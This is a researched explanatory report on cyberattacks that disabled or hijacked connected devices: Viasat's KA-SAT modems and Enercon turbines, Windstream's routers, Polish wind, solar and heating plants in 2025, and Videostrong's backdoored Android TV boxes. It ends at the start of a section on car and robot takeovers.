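Staff were already dealing with a flood of traffic that modems in Ukraine had begun sending at 03:02 UTC, which made it hard for other modems to stay online. Staff forced those modems off the network, but others took over for several hours. Meanwhile, the number of connected modems fell slowly until about 04:15, when large numbers across Europe began dropping off the network over the next 45 minutes. The flood may have distracted staff from the more damaging attack, although Viasat does not describe it as a diversion.

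The attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Viasat believes the attacker aimed to interrupt service, and it found no evidence that the attacker had accessed customers' data or the satellite.

Aerospace America reports that two later studies, one from Johns Hopkins University and one by security researcher Ruben Santamarta, agree with Viasat about the VPN appliance. They offer limited confirmation. The Johns Hopkins study relied on public information, which by then included Viasat's own account. Santamarta examined an attacked modem, but a customer's modem is unlikely to show how someone entered the company's network.

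### Wind turbines that kept running

The attack also cut the remote link to 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. pv magazine's *Satellite cyber attack paralyzes 11GW of German wind turbines* (2022) explains that turbines in areas without mobile coverage use satellites for remote control and monitoring. The headline is misleading because the turbines never stopped working, and Enercon's statement in Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption* places them in central Europe, not only in Germany.

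The turbines switched to automatic mode and kept generating electricity, according to an earlier company statement that Evwind also carried. Each turbine could regulate itself without outside instructions. Grid operators could still reduce the turbines' output if the grid became unstable. The attack damaged the satellite modems, whereas attackers at Polish energy plants in 2025 damaged the controllers.

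Enercon's service staff could no longer monitor the turbines remotely, so the company asked owners and operators to report faults themselves. Enercon said the turbines were never at risk. That seems true of the attack itself, but a fault that remote monitoring would have caught could have gone unnoticed for longer.

### Counting the broken routers

On 25 October 2023, customers of a US internet provider began complaining that their routers showed a steady red light and would not connect. Support staff told them they needed new ones. Seven months later, Lumen's research arm, Black Lotus Labs, published its investigation, *The Pumpkin Eclipse* (2024). The report did not name the provider, but Insurance Journal (2024) matched the details to an outage at Windstream, an Arkansas company. Windstream and the FBI declined to comment.

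Black Lotus Labs had no access to Windstream's systems and worked from the outside:

- The complaints repeatedly mentioned two models, the ActionTec T3200 and T3260.
- The researchers searched Censys' scans of the internet for ActionTec devices and listed the networks that had the most.
- On one of those networks, the number of devices visible from the internet had fallen by about 49% within a week.
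- They compared the identifying text that devices on that network returned to scanners on 27 and 28 October. About 179,000 fewer addresses identified themselves as ActionTec devices.
- Lumen's own traffic records then showed connections between that network and a server that was distributing malware.

Black Lotus Labs first reported more than 600,000 disabled routers, and many news stories still use that number. On 7 June 2024, after hearing from a company involved, it changed the figure to "hundreds of thousands" and said that ActionTec routers were the main devices affected. It now suspects that other makes disappeared from the scans because the provider had taken steps to contain the problem.

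Windstream's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US financial regulator, reports 1,135,600 consumer broadband customers at the end of 2023. A loss of 600,000 routers would equal more than half that number, and a loss of 179,000 would equal about 16%. The lower figure is better supported, but it counts internet addresses rather than routers, and some of those routers may have been working but hidden from the scans.

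The revision may also help explain a puzzle in the original data. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of routers of a US provider destroyed* reports that the number of visible routers made by Sagemcom fell from 875,000 to under 90,000 in three days. Meanwhile, the number of devices from makers other than ActionTec and Sagemcom rose by about 360,000. Windstream could hardly have delivered that many new routers so quickly. Some of the increase may have been existing routers that answered scanners differently after Windstream changed their settings, but nobody has confirmed this.

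### Chalubo and the missing evidence

The malware on the server was Chalubo, which security researchers first identified in 2018. It gives an attacker remote control of a router. It encrypts its communications, deletes its own files, and runs only in memory under a random name. A restart should remove it from memory, but would not repair firmware that the attacker had already damaged.

Chalubo can also run any script its operator sends. Black Lotus Labs thinks the attacker used this feature to fetch a second program that destroyed the firmware, but has not recovered that program. Part of the malware appears to date from the morning of 25 October, the day the outage began.

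Chalubo was common elsewhere. In a 30-day period around the outage, about 330,000 internet addresses communicated with its command servers for at least two days, and the researchers found no similar destruction on other networks. Its operators used about 45 control panels that autumn, and only one was involved in the destruction. The researchers suspect that the attacker bought access to a panel to make the attack harder to trace.

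Black Lotus Labs has "high confidence" that somebody sent a malicious firmware update to cause an outage. One of its reasons is that a manufacturer's faulty update would normally affect only that company's models, but several makes seemed to have failed at Windstream. The June revision weakens this argument because ActionTec routers now appear to account for most of the damage. A faulty update meant only for Windstream's ActionTec routers could have produced a similar pattern.

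The link to Chalubo still makes an attack more likely than an accident, but the motive is unclear. heise online listed a vengeful employee, extortion, a foreign government and a failed attempt to hijack the routers as possible explanations. Black Lotus Labs found no overlap with known state-sponsored groups. On a mailing list for network operators, one member could not tell whether someone had botched an attempt to build a botnet or disabled the routers on purpose. Levine (2024) replied in *600,000 routers bricked* that nobody else knew either.

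### One channel to every modem

The KA-SAT attack was fast because the attacker, after reaching the management network, could send the same commands to tens of thousands of modems at once, whereas Mirai had to break into devices one at a time.

Providers have good reasons to keep such a channel. Deutsche Telekom used one to update its customers' routers after the Mirai attack in 2016, and few of those customers would have managed the update themselves. But the same channel can also be used to disable every device, which makes it a single point of failure. Customers can choose a strong password and install every update and still lose their modems, because the weakness is on the provider's side.

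It is less certain that the Windstream attacker used this channel, because Black Lotus Labs does not know how the attacker got in. It found no published security flaw in either ActionTec model, and suggests that the attacker used weak passwords or an administration page that was open to the internet. Since the damage was limited to one provider, the routers probably shared some weakness specific to Windstream, perhaps in the management system or in settings copied to all its routers. A single mistake in either could have exposed a very large number of homes. Black Lotus Labs advises companies that manage routers to avoid common default passwords and keep management pages off the public internet.

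The same channel is of little use for repairing a device that cannot connect. Viasat fixed some modems with updates over the satellite link, but the tens of thousands that had dropped off were not trying to reconnect. Someone had to reset or replace each of those by hand, so an attack that takes an hour can take the provider weeks to undo.

Dividing the network can limit the damage. Viasat says the KA-SAT attack stayed within one section that served home customers and did not affect the government and mobile users whom Viasat managed directly. The attacker may not have tried to reach them, so this is only modest evidence that the division worked. A device can also keep a protected copy of its software and settings to restore if it fails to connect. Galaxy 15 recovered in a similar way, through a reset that needed no command from the ground.

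### Repairs and replacements

| | KA-SAT home modems | Wind turbines' satellite links | Windstream routers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the original device be repaired? | Yes, with a factory reset | Enercon replaced the damaged modems | Customers could not fix them with a reset |
| What restored service? | Remote updates for some, new modems for others | New satellite modems or a mobile connection | New routers |
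| Who supplied the equipment? | Viasat, through distributors | Enercon | Windstream |
| How long did it take? | Still under way after five weeks | Over half reconnected in 26 days and over 95% in 54 | Not public |

By 30 March 2022 Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems to distributors, even though it said a factory reset would fully restore the damaged ones. It called replacement "the most efficient way to restore service" where remote updates were not enough. Viasat sold its service through distributors and usually had no direct contact with the modems' users, so sending out working units was probably easier than arranging a reset for each customer.

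The claim that the Windstream routers were "permanently inoperable" may be too strong. Black Lotus Labs inferred firmware damage largely because customers needed new hardware. As with Barracuda's gateways, replacement shows that Windstream had no practical way to repair the devices in place, but a workshop might have been able to repair them.

Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines* reports that 677 wind farms with Enercon turbines were back online by 22 March. By 19 April the number was 1,217. Enercon had reserved a large supply of satellite modems, and its service teams worked around the clock to install them. Owners of the last turbines reconnected still went without remote monitoring for more than seven weeks.

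Windstream's customers learned much less. Techdirt's *Mysterious Malware Attack Destroys 600 Routers On One ISP In 72 Hours* (2024) says the company sent out replacements without clearly explaining what had happened. Customers on Reddit said they had to return their old routers, which suggests Windstream owned at least some of them. Levine wondered where the company had found 600,000 replacements and how long it had taken. The revised count means Windstream needed fewer, but it has not publicly answered either question.

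There is no public figure for the cost either. Windstream's filing explains changes in its cost of services in 2023 without mentioning the routers, though it lists $16.1 million for restoring service after a hurricane in 2024. The company may have recorded new routers as capital spending instead. Its number of consumer broadband customers fell by only 30,100 in 2023, so the outage does not seem to have driven many away.

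Black Lotus Labs points out that much of the provider's territory is rural, and that the outage may have cut people there off from emergency services, remote crop monitoring during the harvest, or online medical appointments. It does not document specific cases of harm.

A second connection would have shortened the outage for the wind farms, many of which had no backup. After the attack, Enercon began preparing equipment to switch turbines to a mobile network if the satellite link failed, and it recommended a backup link for all new projects. It planned to offer the equipment to existing customers, who would each have to decide whether to add it.

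## Polish energy plants locked out of their own controllers in 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers disabled equipment that connects at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms to the grid. The same morning, they stopped the controllers at a heating plant and locked them with a new password. These attacks hit industrial controllers, the small computers that operate or monitor physical equipment, whereas the Viasat attack hit modems.

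Most public information about the incident comes from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026, covers the farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August, covers a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Both plants also produce electricity.

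### Inside a farm's substation

Electricity from a wind or solar farm passes through a substation, where a transformer raises it to 110,000 volts for the regional grid. The company that runs that grid, the distribution operator, monitors and controls the substation from a distance, and normally nobody works there. The main devices are:

- a substation controller (engineers call it a remote terminal unit), which reports on the site and carries out the distribution operator's commands
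- a local computer that displays the controller's data to anyone on site
- protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them
- serial device servers, which connect older equipment with serial cables to the site's network
- a cellular router, which provides a backup link to the distribution operator or sometimes the main one
- a firewall, which divides the network into sections and lets technicians log in from outside

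Polish distribution operators typically require traffic between their networks and a substation to pass through a serial link. This makes it harder for an intruder in the substation to reach the operator's network.

### How the attackers got in

Every affected farm had a Fortinet firewall whose remote-access service was open to the internet. Logging in took only a user name and password, with no second factor such as a code from a phone. The attackers gained administrator rights on the firewalls, but CERT Polska could not establish how, because the attackers reset them to factory settings that day and erased much of the evidence. Some of the firewalls had known security flaws that went unfixed for long periods. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites, so one stolen login could have opened many firewalls.

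Dividing the network into sections gave little protection after that, since an administrator of the firewall can change which sections an account may enter.

Several traits of small energy sites make this kind of attack easier, according to *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, an analysis by Dragos, an industrial security company that helped with the response. The sites are numerous, run on tight budgets and need remote access for maintenance. Many are too small for security regulations to apply. They also tend to have similar configurations, so a method that works at one site will probably work at others.

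### What they did to the devices

Past the firewall, the attackers relied mostly on default credentials.

| Device | Way in | What the attackers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitachi substation controllers (most farms) | Default credentials | Installed corrupted firmware | Controllers restarted endlessly |
| Mikronika substation controllers | Default credentials with root access | Deleted the system's files | Controllers failed |
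| Hitachi protection relays (two cases) | Default credentials | Deleted essential files | Relays shut down and would not restart |
| Display computers (some farms) | Default password set by the installer | Ran malware that destroys files | Computers lost data |
| Moxa serial device servers (every farm) | Default credentials | Reset them, then changed the password and network address | Staff could not connect to them |

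The attackers made the Moxa devices unusable without damaging their firmware. They used ordinary setup functions to set a password that the staff did not know and an address that nobody on the network could reach. CERT Polska believes the aim was to slow down repairs.

At least part of the attack was automated. It went through the devices in each section of a network in order of address, and stopped attacking that section if it failed on one device. A single well-protected device could therefore have spared those after it in the same section.

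The display computers provide the best evidence that different passwords would have helped. The attackers logged in to those whose administrator account had the installer's default password. They also tried to break the password on computers that had a different one, but failed, and those computers were unharmed.

There were also warning signs. The attackers changed security settings on a display computer on 8 December. On Christmas Day they scanned the networks and tried to log in at every farm with Mikronika controllers.

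### What the operators lost

Damage to the controllers cut communication between the farms and the distribution operators, so the operators could no longer monitor the farms or control them remotely. The farms kept generating electricity and the national grid remained stable. An alert from CISA, quoted by CyberScoop, likewise describes a loss of "view and control" while production continued.

Production continued because most industrial devices stay in their last known state when they lose contact, as SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* explains. According to *Cyberbezpieczeństwo infrastruktury krytycznej* (Szała, 2026), a presentation by a manager at Mikronika, the attackers had enough access to switch the farms off but did not use it. Dragos could not tell whether the attackers had tried to cause an outage, and thought the operation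 looked rushed.

CERT Polska agrees that the attackers might have interrupted generation, but its analysis indicates that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the grid. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the system was never at risk, but one of the country's senior ministers said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout. *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, a UK government announcement from July 2026, says 500,000 people could have lost electricity. That figure probably refers to the attack on the large plant, which supplies heat to a similar number of customers. It does not fit CERT Polska's findings on the wind and solar farms.

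### Safeguards that nobody had switched on

Some of the Hitachi controllers could have rejected the corrupted firmware by checking its digital signature. Hitachi introduced this check in firmware version 13.2.1, but owners had to turn it on. Three of the four versions in use at the farms were too old to have it, and nobody had turned it on in the fourth.

Turning on the check might not have been enough, because a known flaw allowed an attacker to bypass it. Hitachi fixed the flaw in version 13.7.7, which none of the farms had.

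If the installer had set up the protection relays as Hitachi recommended, the account the attackers used would have been disabled automatically.

SecurityWeek's *Default ICS Credentials Exploited in Destructive Attack on Polish Energy Facilities* reports that Hitachi Energy blamed "insufficient cyber-hygiene within the broader system environment". Tomasz Szała of Mikronika said the attackers had used only default credentials and that there was no evidence of previously unknown flaws. Owners and installers could have prevented much of the damage, but the makers had left them to change the passwords and, in Hitachi's case, to find and activate the signature check. If these safeguards had been on from the start, they would not have depended on every installer remembering them.

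### The malware detection at the large plant

Intruders had been inside the large heating plant's network on and off since March 2025. In July they copied the database that held the plant's user accounts and encrypted passwords. In late 2025 attackers logged in through the plant's Fortinet firewall, again using accounts without a second login factor. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both intrusions.

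Szała says the plant had not changed the stolen passwords by November or December, and that nobody had acted on alerts from its security systems, which had recorded both intrusions. Mikronika's own equipment had failed at other sites, so the company had some reason to point out other people's mistakes. But CERT Polska also found signs of the intrusion in the security software's records from months before the attack.

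On 29 December the attackers used the plant's system for managing Windows computers to distribute DynoWiper, malware that overwrites and deletes files. The antivirus software did not detect it. A second security program, which monitors how software behaves, blocked the malware when it began changing decoy files that no legitimate software had reason to alter. By then DynoWiper was already running on more than 100 machines.

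ESET, which made the security program, reports that the attackers modified DynoWiper and tried twice more that day, probably without success. DynoWiper's behaviour was harder to disguise than its code, because the malware had to change files to destroy them.

The attackers got around the detection program on one server by starting the server from a different operating system, then overwrote parts of its disks. Security software installed in Windows cannot intervene when Windows is not running. Szała adds that the attackers had enough authority to switch the detection program off but did not. This was lucky for the plant, especially as the program had already blocked their first attempt.

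At the manufacturing company, the attackers had prepared for a password change. They left scripts on its firewall that retrieved an administrator's password every week and sent it to them. The scripts were visible in the firewall's control panel, but if the owner had changed the password without looking there, the scripts would have sent the attackers the new one.

### Who was responsible

ESET attributed DynoWiper with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence. It cited similarities with malware Sandworm had used in Ukraine and how the attackers distributed DynoWiper. Dragos named a closely related group, Electrum, with moderate confidence.

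CERT Polska looked instead at the servers and hijacked routers used in the attack. These largely matched equipment used by a different Russian group, which Cisco calls Static Tundra. CERT Polska considered DynoWiper's resemblance to Sandworm's malware too slight to establish who was responsible. The malware used at the manufacturing company didn't help identify the attackers either, because a language model had probably written most of it and it had no distinctive features.

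On 13 July 2026 Britain and the EU formally blamed the attack on Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services* lists Static Tundra among Centre 16's other names, so the governments sided with CERT Polska on who was responsible. In its statement, EEAS's *Cyber / Russia*, the EU also holds Centre 16 responsible for sabotage at "combined heating and power plants".

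The two attributions may be partly compatible. ESET had attributed only the file-destroying malware to Sandworm and said that another group might have carried out the earlier steps. In their statements, Britain and the EU did not discuss that possibility or give evidence for their conclusion. The Kremlin has repeatedly denied carrying out cyberattacks, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.

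The same day, the United States and a dozen allies published a warning, NSA's *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (2026). According to The Record, it says Centre 16 scans the internet for devices with default or weak credentials.

### The smaller plant and the locked controllers

At about 7 a.m. on 29 December, hackers attacked the industrial control systems at the smaller heating plant. They put Siemens controllers into stop mode and set a password that prevented staff from restarting them or changing their programs. A steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant shut down. The plant could no longer generate heat and electricity together.

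Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant assumed the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. Staff could see that the controllers had stopped but not who had stopped them. The plant told CERT Polska about the event for information only, and the team investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day. CERT Polska now urges companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. EU law requires less, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*.

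The attackers were active in the plant's network from about 5:30 until 10:10. They also reset seven Moxa serial device servers and three network switches, then gave them new passwords and unreachable addresses, as they had at the farms. Staff began restoring equipment at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. The attackers might have been able to attack the restored controllers again, but CERT Polska does not report a second attack.

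### From a wind farm to a heating plant

The plant's firewall had withstood the attackers' attempts to log in. They had entered by another route, which took CERT Polska more than three months to reconstruct:

1. The attackers got through the firewall at a wind farm.
2. They logged in to the farm's cellular router, which was connected to a private mobile network that the distribution operator used to communicate with remote sites.
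3. From 18 December they searched that network and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default credentials.
4. This controller was also connected to the plant's internal network, so they used it to reach the Siemens controllers.

The only direct connection between the farm and the plant was the private mobile network, which was configured to let any device on it contact any other. An intruder at the farm could therefore exploit the weak password at the plant. The farm had followed the distribution operator's rule about using a serial link, but no rule covered the router's administration page.

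The company that installed the farm's router had changed its factory password, so default credentials do not explain how the attackers got into that device. CERT Polska could not determine whether they had obtained the new password or exploited a flaw.

On 19 January 2026, before investigators understood this route, the Polish government issued security advice to renewable energy companies. A presentation published by ERRA (2026), an association of energy regulators, summarises the advice. The government told companies to remove default passwords, require a second login factor and back up their configurations. It listed private mobile networks as an additional protection.

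A private network is safer than connecting a controller directly to the internet, but only if its operator blocks unnecessary contact between the devices on it. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes networks without this restriction as common in Poland and, to the team's knowledge, widely used abroad. CERT Polska now advises plants to trust a private mobile network no more than the internet if they cannot check its security themselves.

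### Staff, backups and broken hardware

The plant's staff regained control of their Siemens controllers by restoring the factory settings, which removed the attackers' password, and then loading backups of the programs that ran the equipment. They needed the backups because a controller with factory settings has no instructions for running a particular turbine. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity.

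CERT Polska credits the operators' quick response but does not say whether they ran any equipment by hand. Manual operation may have helped, but the public evidence shows only that the staff and the backups did. The wind and solar farms kept generating without instructions, so nobody needed to take over.

Resetting the controllers also erased their logs, and Siemens confirmed that nobody could recover them. The plant's staff could hardly have left the turbine off in midwinter to preserve evidence, especially when they thought a contractor was to blame. The wind farm's cellular router helped investigators because its older software kept a record of logins even after the attackers reset it.

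The controller the attackers had used to enter the plant never recovered. They had damaged the part of its storage that records where the rest of the data is kept, and a factory reset did not repair it. CERT Polska's laboratory prepared to remove the memory chip to look for evidence, but could not recover any data from the device.

The farms were harder to recover because the attackers had destroyed software there. At the smaller plant, they had mostly used the stop and password functions built into the Siemens controllers. Phil Tonkin of Dragos told SecurityWeek that engineers had developed a way to repair the substation controllers, but that some devices were too badly damaged to restore on site. CERT Polska does not say how long the farms remained out of contact.

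An owner can restore a backup only to a device that can still load it. After the attack, CISA advised operators that cannot yet install updates with firmware verification to account for inoperative devices in their emergency plans, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*. For an unstaffed substation, that could mean keeping a spare controller ready and having someone available to install it.

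## Android TV boxes sold with a backdoor

Staff at the Polish heating plant got their controllers back by restoring the factory settings. A factory reset would not help the owners of some Android TV boxes, because the boxes left the factory with a backdoor installed. These small devices run Google's Android operating system and play streaming services on a television. In late October 2026, Google and several partners shut down the servers behind a backdoor called x.cpe, which had turned more than 1.3 million of the boxes into a botnet.

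Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes "with high confidence" that the manufacturer, Videostrong Technology, built and ran the backdoor to make money. If so, the buyers never had sole control of their boxes.

### What the backdoor allowed

The backdoor was part of the firmware and had more authority than any app an owner could install. The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026) lists what its operators could do:

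- install apps without the owner knowing
- run commands
- capture whatever was on the screen
- map the home network that the box was connected to

Google saw Videostrong's operators take live screenshots, send keystrokes and copy account details.

The backdoor also turned off the app checks in Google Play Protect, Android's built-in security feature. *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the backdoor erased the records of what the user had agreed to. If an owner uninstalled the backdoor, it reinstalled itself at the next restart from a protected part of the box's storage.

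Owners could still choose a film or unplug the box, but they could not refuse Videostrong's commands. They also had no practical way to see what the box was running or to restore clean software.

### How access earned money

Videostrong sold criminal groups access to the boxes and loaded their programs onto them. Some of these programs were used for ad fraud, generating views and clicks that advertisers paid for even though no person had made them.

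Most of the others turned the box into a residential proxy, which relays strangers' internet traffic through a home connection. Websites tend to trust home addresses more than data-centre addresses, so people pay to use them. Some customers want to hide their location, while others want to break into accounts or copy websites in bulk. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) reports that Google found as many as three proxy programs on a single box.

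The owner of a backdoored box pays for the bandwidth that strangers use and may also be blamed for what they do with it. For example, a stranger's attempts to guess passwords could appear to come from the owner's internet address (Arntz, 2026, *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals*).

Some of the proxy companies are large businesses. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) says infected boxes routinely downloaded software from AppSalt, also known as Honeygain. Its owner, Oxylabs, raised money in October 2026 at a reported valuation of $3.6 billion and did not respond to the blog's request for comment. Another supplier, NetNut, belonged to a publicly traded company. The FBI and its partners had seized hundreds of NetNut's web addresses in July over a separate botnet of TV boxes. These companies gained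 home connections whose owners had not agreed to share them, though finding a company's software on a hijacked box does not prove that the company knew how it got there.

Proxy software can also endanger other devices in the home. A home router normally blocks outsiders from reaching the devices behind it, but a proxy relays traffic from inside the network. In January 2026 Synthient, a start-up that tracks proxy services, showed how the Kimwolf botnet had infected millions of TV boxes this way. Its operators exploited a flaw in the proxy services to reach other Android devices on the same home networks. Dozens of proxy companies fixed the flaw after Synthient published its research.

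### How many boxes

Google's figure of more than 1.3 million is for TV boxes that the backdoor had enrolled in the botnet. The Hacker News reports that TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, counted 1,472,554 infected devices across 206 models between 3 June and 1 October 2026. TrendAI says the real number is at least that high. Its total may be larger than Google's partly because the backdoor was also found in karaoke machines, digital signs and devices for remote medical care.

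Malaysia, Brazil, Iraq, Mexico and Taiwan had the most infected devices in TrendAI's count. The United States, Germany, Britain, Australia and Canada had about 26,000 to 42,000 each. Synthient's founder, Ben Brundage, told Krebs on Security that the figure of 1.3 million was "highly conservative".

Google also expects the takedown to cut criminals off from at least 10 million more devices without x.cpe. The groups that bought access from Videostrong had spread their programs to these devices in other ways, and the servers Google took down controlled those programs wherever they were running.

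### The case against Videostrong

Google rejects the idea that a rogue employee or a mistake was responsible for the malware. *A major Android TV box maker just got busted by Google* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google found it in many models and brands over the years. Google also found dedicated servers, and settings that kept changing to avoid detection and manage the paying groups. An employee could hardly have run all that in secret for so long.

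Synthient reached a similar conclusion after examining a popular MECOOL box, which contained Videostrong's malware. Synthient also helped with the takedown, so its check was not entirely independent. It had worked with the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, to buy and take apart popular TV boxes. The studios have their own reasons to dislike these boxes, many of which offer pirated films. However, anyone can buy a MECOOL box and repeat the examination.

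Reports differ on which company is behind MECOOL. Simons treats it as Videostrong's own brand, while Krebs on Security, citing Synthient, says it is sold by Skyworth Technology, a publicly traded Chinese company. Both could be partly right, since Videostrong makes boxes both under its own name and for other brands.

News reports from the first days after the takedown include no reply from Videostrong. Simons asked MECOOL for comment but had received no answer when the article appeared on 3 November.

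### Why the takedown did not return control

Google used legal action to take down the web addresses and servers used to send commands to the boxes. As with a sinkhole, this left the backdoor in the firmware. Arntz warns that other criminals could exploit it.

Since August, the operators had been installing new malware disguised as system apps, so some boxes now have more than one program to remove. Several versions of the new malware exploit a flaw to copy themselves into the part of storage that holds Android, which makes them harder to remove.

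Unlike PlugX, x.cpe comes back after an uninstall, so a lasting fix would need clean firmware, which would normally come from the manufacturer. Owners would then have to trust the company that Google says built the backdoor, whereas owners of Xiongmai's cameras had to wait for a careless company to fix its product.

Google has banned Videostrong from making certified Android devices and from supplying software to other certified makers. It has also tightened its firmware checks on certified TV boxes. These steps mostly protect future buyers.

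### What owners can do

Owners first have to find out whether their box is infected, which is difficult. Synthient published a list of 182 model names seen in the campaign but warned that a matching name alone does not confirm an infection. Google had not published a complete list of models when Arntz wrote.

Arntz advises anyone who suspects a box to disconnect it and ask the seller or manufacturer for clean firmware or a replacement. The seller is probably the better choice, since firmware from Videostrong would be hard to trust. Simons recommends that owners wipe MECOOL boxes and stop using them. Wiping a box should remove the owner's data before disposal, but it leaves the backdoor in place. Anyone who logged in to accounts on an infected box should change those passwords from another device, because the operators copied account details and could capture the screen.

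Disconnecting the box from the internet stops the strangers' traffic, but a streaming box is of little use offline. In practice, most owners will have to buy another one, and switching brands may not avoid the problem because Videostrong supplied several of them.

### The BADBOX family

In 2023 the security company HUMAN described BADBOX, a backdoor in the firmware of cheap Android devices. Tom's Guide's *Thousands of Android TV boxes infected with dangerous malware linked to fraud* reports that HUMAN found at least 74,000 phones, tablets and TV boxes with signs of infection, and evidence that at least 200 models might be affected. Some devices were already infected when the buyer opened the packaging.

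In December 2024, Germany's national cybersecurity office, the BSI, had internet providers redirect traffic from about 30,000 infected devices there to a sinkhole. The devices included digital picture frames and media players. The malware stayed in their firmware, as x.cpe did.

By 2025 a successor, BADBOX 2.0, had spread to more than 10 million devices in 222 countries and territories, according to *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (Zorz, 2026). That July, Google sued 25 unnamed people and organisations in China that it believed were running the botnet. The lawsuit let Google seek court orders against the botnet's servers, but owners still had the infected boxes.

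HUMAN announced in November 2026 that it had disrupted a third version, BADBOX 3.0. At its peak, it sent about 40 billion requests a day offering advertising space for sale, more than 4% of the internet television traffic HUMAN observed. The boxes played video ads in a hidden window and falsely reported that the ads were running in well-known streaming apps. They also joined eleven proxy networks, one of which HUMAN believes is the BADBOX 2.0 proxy network under a new name.

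The operators had prepared for a takedown by storing their programs on public code-sharing websites and keeping copies in several other places. Antivirus products detected almost none of the newer programs. HUMAN expects the operators to adapt again, as they did after the 2025 takedown, according to the security news site ThreatRoundup (2026).

HUMAN links BADBOX 3.0 to another Chinese manufacturer, TXCZ. Some of its malicious programs check that they are on a TXCZ device before they run, and the company's boxes come with a TXCZ app that has system-level permissions. This is good evidence that someone designed the programs for TXCZ's boxes, but weaker evidence that TXCZ's managers approved them.

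The Vo1d malware, which the antivirus company Doctor Web described in 2024, infected about 1.3 million TV boxes but is a separate case from boxes sold with a backdoor. SecurityWeek reported that Doctor Web did not know how Vo1d got onto the boxes. The company suggested that other malware might have exploited flaws in old versions of Android, or that owners might have installed unofficial firmware.

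### Does a deliberate backdoor count as weak security?

x.cpe did what Google says its maker wanted, so in one sense it was not a security failure. Nobody had to guess a password or exploit an unpatched flaw to get into the boxes, so an owner who followed all the usual advice would still have had the backdoor. Britain's ban on shared factory passwords would not have stopped it.

Buyers rely on others to check what they cannot, and several of those checks failed. Google requires makers of certified Android devices to pass compatibility and security tests. Videostrong passed them by loading the malicious code only after a box first started, so the tests did not catch it. Google says it has closed this gap, but a test before sale cannot guarantee what a device will do later if the maker can still change its software.

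Arntz describes the 1.3 million Videostrong boxes as Play Protect certified. This complicates HUMAN's advice to buyers to choose familiar brands, use official app stores and check for that certification, because a buyer who checked could still have ended up with one of these boxes. Certification is still worth looking for, since Google can ban a certified maker and the boxes in the original BADBOX and Vo1d cases were not certified.

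Krebs on Security (2025) found Superbox streaming devices on sale at Best Buy and Walmart for about $400. They were advertised as offering more than 2,200 channels and streaming services for a one-time fee, but security experts warned that they required software that relayed strangers' traffic. MECOOL boxes were sold on Amazon and AliExpress, and according to Synthient's report, their sales took off after Linus Tech Tips, a YouTube channel with nearly 17 million subscribers, endorsed them in 2023. A reviewer who tests picture quality and speed is unlikely to notice a backdoor like this one.

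*Read This Before You Buy That TV Streaming Stick* describes another product advertised on Amazon, the H96 streaming stick. Much as researchers had done with PlugX, the researcher Falé acquired a web address that had been collecting data from tens of thousands of these sticks. Nearly all of them falsely identified themselves as mobile phones from companies such as Samsung and Xiaomi.

x.cpe therefore reasonably counts as a case of weak security, but the weakness was in the checks on manufacturers rather than in anything the owners did. A manufacturer's backdoor is also an ordinary security risk, because others may use it too.

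It can be hard to tell whether a maker installed a backdoor on purpose. In August 2026 Jacob Baines of the security company VulnCheck reported that routers from the Chinese maker Zbtlink came with a backdoor that accepted remote commands with root access. Zbtlink denied the allegation but halted firmware downloads to deal with the problem, according to TechRadar's *Another top router maker accused of firmware having backdoors*. The maker's intent matters to owners mainly when it offers new firmware. An update from Zbtlink could fix the backdoor if it was a mistake, but if it was deliberate, owners would need someone else to check the update.

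## Cars and robots that researchers took over

Unlike a TV box, a car or robot can move, so someone who takes it over can injure people. The best-known takeovers, of a Jeep in 2015 and Unitree's walking robots in 2025 and 2026, were demonstrations by security researchers, not crimes. The household robots that strangers have hijacked were vacuum cleaners.

### From the radio to the brakes

In July 2015 Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security company IOActive took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while it was on a highway. Andy Greenberg, a Wired reporter, had volunteered to drive it, according to Fortune (2015).

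Car makers had played down earlier research of this kind. In 2010 researchers at two American universities showed that anyone who could send messages on a car's internal network could stop the engine and interfere with the brakes. Critics replied that an attacker with that much access could cut a cable instead. The researchers repeated the attack remotely a year later, but did not name the car or explain their method in detail. When Miller and Valasek later published attacks on a Ford and a Toyota, Toyota pointed out that the attacks had required physical access and called its own systems "robust and secure".

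Valasek and Miller (2015) set out to answer that objection in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*. They chose the 2014 Cherokee because it was within their budget and, when they compared the internal designs of many models, it seemed relatively easy to attack.

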